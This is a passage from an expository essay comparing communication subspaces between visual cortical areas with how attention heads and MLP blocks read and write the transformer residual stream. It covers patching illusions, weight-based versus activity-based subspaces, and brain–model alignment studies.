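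Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general alternative to the dormant-pathway explanation of such results. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching orthogonal parts add up to the effect of patching the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction. For example, if one MLP direction contributes 46.7% and the whole block −8%, the remaining directions must contribute about −55%.

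Training that rewards a larger effect tends to find such parts. In a film-review task with a small Qwen model, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one direction in the last state before the output. Patching it moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input instead of rewarding a larger effect. They recommend always reporting the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, because that comparison involves no training.

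Merullo and colleagues considered whether their inhibition channels could be an illusion of this kind. Patching along the channels reduced the preference for the correct name by 97.5%. The researchers found the directions by decomposing the weights, not by training for a large effect, which makes such an illusion less likely. Patching still shows only what the channels can do when an experimenter sets them. The better evidence that the model normally relies on them is that inhibition fell by 7 to 14% when the researchers deleted one part without replacing it.

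## Where the comparison between cortex and transformers holds and where it fails

A cortical area that follows a few patterns of V1 activity resembles an attention head that reads a few dimensions of the residual stream. The resemblance consists of four separate claims:

1. A receiver responds to few of the sender's dimensions.
2. The dimensions it ignores can carry other content.
3. Several receivers can read different parts of the same population.
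4. The activity that affects a receiver need not be the activity that varies most.

### How well each claim holds

An attention head uses few dimensions by construction. In GPT-2 small, its value weights turn 768 numbers into 64. This limit is not trivial, because the residual stream itself varies in many dimensions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) analysed 10 million activity vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the stream's effective rank, a graded count of the dimensions in use, was about 90% of the maximum. For V2, the small number of dimensions is an estimate from regressions on a few dozen neurons, and only the comparison with the V1 target is secure.

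Designers choose the head dimension of a transformer, so it is a poor counterpart to a communication subspace. Merullo and colleagues found channels of one or two dimensions between attention heads, and these are a better counterpart because training produced them.

There is good evidence that the dimensions one transformer component ignores carry other content. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) split the residual stream after a model's fifth layer into separate subspaces. A 32-dimensional subspace held position, a 64-dimensional one held repetition in the text, and five others mostly held the last few tokens. An attention head that read only position would ignore the other subspaces, but other components could still read them. In V1, the activity that doesn't predict V2 still predicts other V1 neurons, but nobody knows what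 it represents. Preparation for a reach is a clearer cortical example, because the activity that doesn't drive the muscles depends on the upcoming movement.

The claim about several receivers also has more support in transformers. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) compared 11-dimensional subspaces of the 128-dimensional residual stream in a small transformer. The average cosine was 0.92 between what attention writes and what the MLP block reads, and 0.89 between what the MLP block writes and what the unembedding reads. It was only 0.33 between the MLP block's read and write subspaces, close to the average of a little under 0.3 expected for random subspaces of this size. The MLP block and the unembedding must therefore read largely different parts of the stream.

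For larger models, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) compared the composition score of every pair of components with the score for randomly oriented weights. For value composition in GPT-2 small, 25% of head pairs were significantly more aligned than chance and 65% were significantly less aligned. Many heads thus write mostly outside the dimensions that a given later head copies from.

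Cortical subspaces for different targets overlap more than those in transformers. In mice, the subspaces an area uses to predict activity in two other areas tended to be closer to each other than to the subspace that predicts activity within the area itself. Iyer and colleagues also found that between-area subspaces moved closer to within-area ones while a wave of activity spread forward through the visual areas. How separate the subspaces are therefore depends partly on when one measures them.

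The fourth claim holds in both systems, but with qualifications. The V1 dimensions that predict V2 activity differ from V1's dominant dimensions but partly overlap with them. In transformers, Wang looked for two dimensions of the residual stream that are critical for induction, the copying that induction heads do. Wang found the ten directions most strongly coupled to the heads and the input and output matrices, then kept the two that carry the most position information relative to token information. Wang deleted these two from the stream at every layer and compared the damage with that from deleting the top two principal components of the activity.

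| Model | Dimensions deleted | Induction lost | Rise in error on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Wang's two | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 small | Top two principal components | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Wang's two | 89.5% | 8.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Top two principal components | 84.5% | 8.2 |

The error is in natural-log units, so a rise of 1.6 means the typical probability of the correct next token falls to a fifth of its former value, and a rise of 7.0 means it falls to about a thousandth. In GPT-2 small, Wang's dimensions therefore affect induction fairly selectively, while the dominant ones affect nearly everything. In Pythia-6.9B, Wang's dimensions are not selective, and one of them lies close to the dominant plane, with a cosine of 0.83. The dimensions that vary most usually matter, but others can matter too.

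### What the weights permit and what the activity uses

"The dimensions a receiver reads" can mean either a weight-based or an activity-based subspace. A weight-based subspace contains every pattern the receiver would respond to if the source produced it. An activity-based subspace contains the patterns that the source actually produces and that predict the receiver's activity.

Neurons A and B from the first section illustrate the difference. A receives the summed activity of source neurons 1 and 2, and B receives that of neurons 2 and 3, so the map has rank 2. Suppose the activity of neurons 1 and 3 always rises and falls together while that of neuron 2 stays constant.

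| Source activity | Input to A | Input to B |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 2) | 8 | 5 |
| (6, 3, 3) | 9 | 6 |
| (7, 3, 4) | 10 | 7 |

The inputs to A and B now vary together, so a regression finds only one predictive dimension. The map still has a second dimension, but it carries no signal because the source varies in only one direction. If neuron 1 also varied independently, the regression would find both dimensions.

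The regression also gets the direction wrong. With a small ridge penalty, it estimates A's weights as about (0.5, 0, 0.5), although the true weights are (1, 1, 0). Two-thirds of the squared length of the estimated pattern lies along (1, −1, 1), the one direction that affects neither A nor B. The estimate predicts the recorded activity perfectly, but it implies that stimulating neuron 2 would do nothing, when it would actually raise the input to both A and B.

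Neuroscientists estimate communication subspaces from recorded activity because they rarely know the synaptic connections. Most results on attention heads come from the model's weights, though researchers often follow them with interventions. The figure of 2.2 dimensions for V1 activity that predicts V2 therefore describes what the cortex used during an experiment, while the 64 dimensions of an attention head describe what the head could use.

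A weight matrix can have a much higher rank than the data passing through it use. Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, examined transformers trained to recognise images. Most of the weight matrices appeared to have full rank, but the data used on average only 35% of the available space in one model and 20% in a larger one. This share also depends on how a network is trained, and training without labels raised it to as much as 70%.

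Engineers who compress language models combine weights and activity as reduced-rank regression does. *LRCC* (2026) describes a method that runs text through a model and collects the inputs X to a layer with weights W. The method finds the leading patterns V of the output XW and replaces W with WVVᵀ. These are the last two steps of reduced-rank regression, with the true weights in place of the least-squares estimate. Since engineers know W, any difference between the compressed and original weights comes from the choice of rank. Sampling error and unrecorded neurons also affect a neuroscientist's estimate.

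### One shared space and many separate ones

Transformer layers all read from and write to the same space, the residual stream, so researchers can measure the angle between a direction one layer writes and a direction another reads. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that even the individual coordinates of the residual stream keep similar values from layer to layer. But V1 and V2 have different neurons, so the angle between a V1 pattern and a V2 pattern is undefined until someone estimates a map from one space to the other.

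The nearest cortical counterpart to communication between two attention heads occurs within a single area, such as V2. V1 evokes activity along certain directions in the space of V2 activity, and V4 reads activity along certain directions in the same space. In Clark and Beiran's model, a signal passes through the middle region only if these two sets of directions overlap, much as one head affects another only if the second reads where the first writes. The cortical case is harder to analyse because V2's own circuits can transform the activity before V4 reads it. *The neuroscience of transformers* (König and Negrello, 2026) also looks for counterparts within an area, relating transformer operations to the layers of a cortical column.

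The shared stream also keeps private dimensions available to later layers. If a head in layer 5 reads only two of the stream's 768 dimensions, layer 6 can still read the other 766. A cortical area that received V1's signals only through V2 would lose every V1 dimension that V2 didn't read. Direct connections, such as the one from V1 to V4, avoid this loss, but they don't exist between every pair of areas.

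Transformers use this long reach. In GPT-2 small, Wang found that heads in the first layer align less than chance with heads in the next seven layers but strongly with those in the last two. Their output can stay in the stream until a later layer uses it. A head can also read what the model computed at any earlier position within its attention window. Cortical activity fades unless a circuit sustains it, so a signal that V4 uses half a second later has to be held somewhere or sent again.

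Cortex also has feedback, so V2 influences V1 while V1 influences V2, and the signals take several milliseconds to travel. In a transformer, layers run in a fixed order, and later layers can't affect earlier ones until the model has produced a token and takes it in as new input. Transformers are therefore useful for testing methods that infer the direction of information flow. Wu and Pillow suggest studying flow in the opposite direction by swapping the two populations in the regression. In a transformer, predicting an early layer from a later one at the same position would usually succeed, because the later layer's activity contains much of the earlier layer's, even though no signal runs backwards. So a successful regression with the populations swapped isn't evidence of feedback in cortex either.

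The difference in what researchers can change is at least as important. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists direct editing as one of the main differences between the two kinds of system. Bushnaq and colleagues manually rewrote the weights that a small language model uses to predict words about emotions, and Wang could delete two of Pythia-6.9B's 4,096 residual stream dimensions while leaving the others alone. By contrast, the silencing experiments in mice removed all of an area's output, including any private patterns.

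### Testing the regression on a network with known weights

A like-for-like comparison would sample some of a transformer's units and apply reduced-rank regression, as studies of cortex do, and then check the result against the true weights.

A transformer normally produces the same activity each time it processes the same text, so it lacks the residual fluctuations that neuroscientists analyse. Researchers can create them by adding small random changes to the activity. The table shows how such a test could match the V1–V2 recordings.

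| V1–V2 recordings | Transformer |
|---|---|
| About 100 V1 neurons as the source | 100 of the stream's 768 coordinates |
| About 22 V2 neurons as the target | 22 of a head's 64 value numbers |
| About 22 other V1 neurons as a control | 22 other coordinates of the same stream |
| 4,000 time bins from one grating | 4,000 runs of one text with different noise |
| Unknown synapses | Known value weights |

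The regression's result depends on where the experimenter adds the noise. If the noise enters the stream just before the head and has equal variance in every direction, the gains alone determine the order of the dimensions, so a regression on the full stream recovers the weight-based subspace. If it enters at the embeddings, the earlier layers amplify some directions and suppress others, and the regression returns an activity-based subspace. Comparing the two results would show how much of the communication subspace comes from the source's activity. The V1-style control needs noise at the embeddings, because noise added just before the head is independent across coordinates, so one coordinate's noise can't be predicted from another's.

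Sampling only some of the stream's coordinates would be enough to make the connection look weak. If the coordinates are independent noise with equal variance, 100 of the 768 predict on average about 13% of the variance in the value numbers, even though all 768 together determine those numbers completely. This 13% is close to the 15% of V2 variance that V1 neurons predicted in the monkeys.

This full test does not seem to have been run on a transformer, but several studies have run parts of it. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* mentions that communication subspaces also occur in artificial networks, citing *Communication Subspaces Align with Training in ANNs* by Poggi, Mihalas and Mastrovito (2024). They studied ResNet-50, an image-recognition network whose skip connections add a block's input to its output, as in a transformer's residual stream.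 They measured the angles between the network's activity and its weights, and between pairs of weight layers, before and after training.

Activity was more aligned with the weights after training, though the effect was smaller in deeper layers. Pairs of weight layers were also more aligned throughout the network, whether they were connected directly, by a branch or by a skip connection. Poggi and colleagues conclude that such alignment is essential for deep networks to work, but their comparison shows only that it develops with training. Showing that it is essential would require removing it. The angles also don't measure how many dimensions a regression would need. If anything, the result counts against a strong version of the fourth claim, since training brought activity and readout closer together.

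A circuit theory by Pal and colleagues, which cites this work, offers a partial test of whether a low-dimensional communication subspace requires a low-rank connection, because the connections in their model are known. They describe the matrix from V1 to V2 as diagonally dominant. If that holds in the strict mathematical sense, the matrix has full rank, which is 72 in their model. Yet the model's communication subspace is low-dimensional, so its low dimensionality doesn't require a low-rank connection.

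*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* checked this more directly, by measuring the smallest angle between an estimated communication subspace and the subspace defined by the connection weights built into its model of auditory and prefrontal cortex. This measure suits a rank-one connection, but for a higher-rank connection the angle would be zero if the subspaces shared a single direction, even if all the other estimated directions were wrong.

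*Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) inferred individual connections in simulated networks of spiking neurons by measuring how well one neuron's past activity predicts another's future activity. It compared the inferred connections with the real ones across many network layouts and levels of activity. Accuracy depended on both, and was highest when the activity was most complex, except in highly modular networks. Cortex is also modular, so a method that works on one simulated network may still fail on cortical recordings.

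### Predicting a brain without communicating with it

Reduced-rank regression can also relate two systems that are not connected. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* predicted listeners' brain activity from language models' internal vectors, and needed only 1 to 3% of the vectors' dimensions for full accuracy. For recordings from people who heard a podcast, 20 dimensions were enough on average, whereas principal components generally required hundreds. Subspaces learned from other listeners also worked well for a new listener.

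In these results, as in a communication subspace, only a few dimensions are predictive, and they differ from the dominant ones. But the model and the listeners received the same words as a common input, and no signal passed from the model to the listeners.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) separated a vision model's activity into subspaces for style and content. The style subspace better predicted activity in V1 and V2, and the content subspace better predicted activity in higher visual areas. This resembles different cortical areas receiving different parts of one population's activity, but these visual areas receive no input from the model.

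Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a framework for identifying which dimensions of a person's brain responses can be predicted from another person's brain or from a vision model. They used data from eight people who each saw the same 515 photographs several times in a brain scanner. They analyzed seven regions in each hemisphere, from V1 to V4.

The procedure has three steps:

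1. Split the repeated responses to each photograph into two halves and predict one half from the other with a low-rank ridge regression. Repeat this with many different splits. Response patterns that keep appearing in the predictions are reproducible, and each gets a weight according to how consistently it appears.
2. Predict the same person's responses from another brain or from a vision model. The predicted responses span a "predictive subspace" of the target's response space.
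3. Measure how much of each reproducible pattern lies in that subspace, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it, and average the values using the weights from step 1.

For example, if two patterns have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and a source covers all of the first and half of the second, the source's score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

The first three patterns held 88.6% of the total weight on average. Other people's brains covered 0.96 of the leading pattern and 0.87 of the leading ten. Nakamura and colleagues then compared trained vision models with randomly initialised models of the same design, using 29 pairs whose prediction accuracies differed by no more than 0.01. The trained models' coverage, averaged over the leading ten scores, was 0.149 higher. In 21 of the 29 pairs, the trained model's advantage was larger than the difference in 90% of equally accurate pairs of human brains.

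Judged by accuracy alone, those models would have seemed equally brain-like. But coverage is also limited, because it shows only that predictions vary along a pattern, and that variation may be wrong.

The framework measures alignment, or how similarly two systems respond to the same images. The systems it compares, whether two participants' visual cortices or a visual cortex and a vision model, are not connected to each other. The framework averages repeated responses to bring out what the image evokes, whereas the V1–V2 analysis subtracts that average and keeps the trial-by-trial fluctuations. The framework also identifies patterns in the target, while a communication subspace consists of patterns in the source. Nakamura and colleagues borrowed the idea of selective, low-dimensional prediction from communication-subspace research but do not present their subspaces as channels.

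### A shared solution or a matter of counting

One interpretation is that brains and transformers solve the same problem in similar ways. Each has to make many signals available while keeping most of them from disturbing a given receiver. *Flexible inter-areal computations through low-rank communication subspaces* (Barbosa and Ostojic, 2022) treats these subspaces as a basis for flexible computation across brain regions. In Clark and Beiran's model, low-rank links also keep chaotic activity within a region, which may be another benefit.

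The other interpretation is that any linear readout with fewer dimensions than its input would show the same resemblance. A head with random weights would also discard most of the stream, whatever the stream contained. Two such heads would read largely different subspaces, and each would capture on average only a twelfth of the squared length of the stream's dominant direction. All four claims would therefore be true of an untrained transformer, which routes nothing useful.

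Training evidently arranges what heads read and write in ways that counting does not explain, and this arrangement affects what the model can do. Wang found that before training, only 2 to 3% of head pairs were aligned significantly more than chance, and a similar share significantly less. After training, 70 to 89% of pairs were significantly above or below chance. In two Pythia models, strong alignment appeared within the first thousand training steps, and avoidance developed between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and kept growing. When Wang disabled a group of 30 heads identified from the weights of GPT-2 small, induction fell by 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size from the same layers.

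The number of neurons doesn't explain the low dimensionality in cortex either. V2 is large and receives dense input from V1, so its neuron count would allow far more than two or five dimensions. Predicting the activity of the V1 target sample also took more dimensions than predicting that of a V2 sample of the same size. But the low dimensionality may reflect limited variety in V1 activity or the dynamics of V2, in which case it would not be a routing solution like the learned channels between attention heads.

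MLP blocks would provide a fairer comparison than attention heads, because their input weights impose no bottleneck. Researchers could add noise at the embeddings of a trained and an untrained model, then count the residual stream dimensions needed to predict a sample of hidden units and a matched sample of other stream coordinates. If predicting the hidden units took fewer dimensions than predicting the stream coordinates only in the trained model, the difference would come from learning. Any such difference in the untrained model would show how much the architecture and the method contribute.
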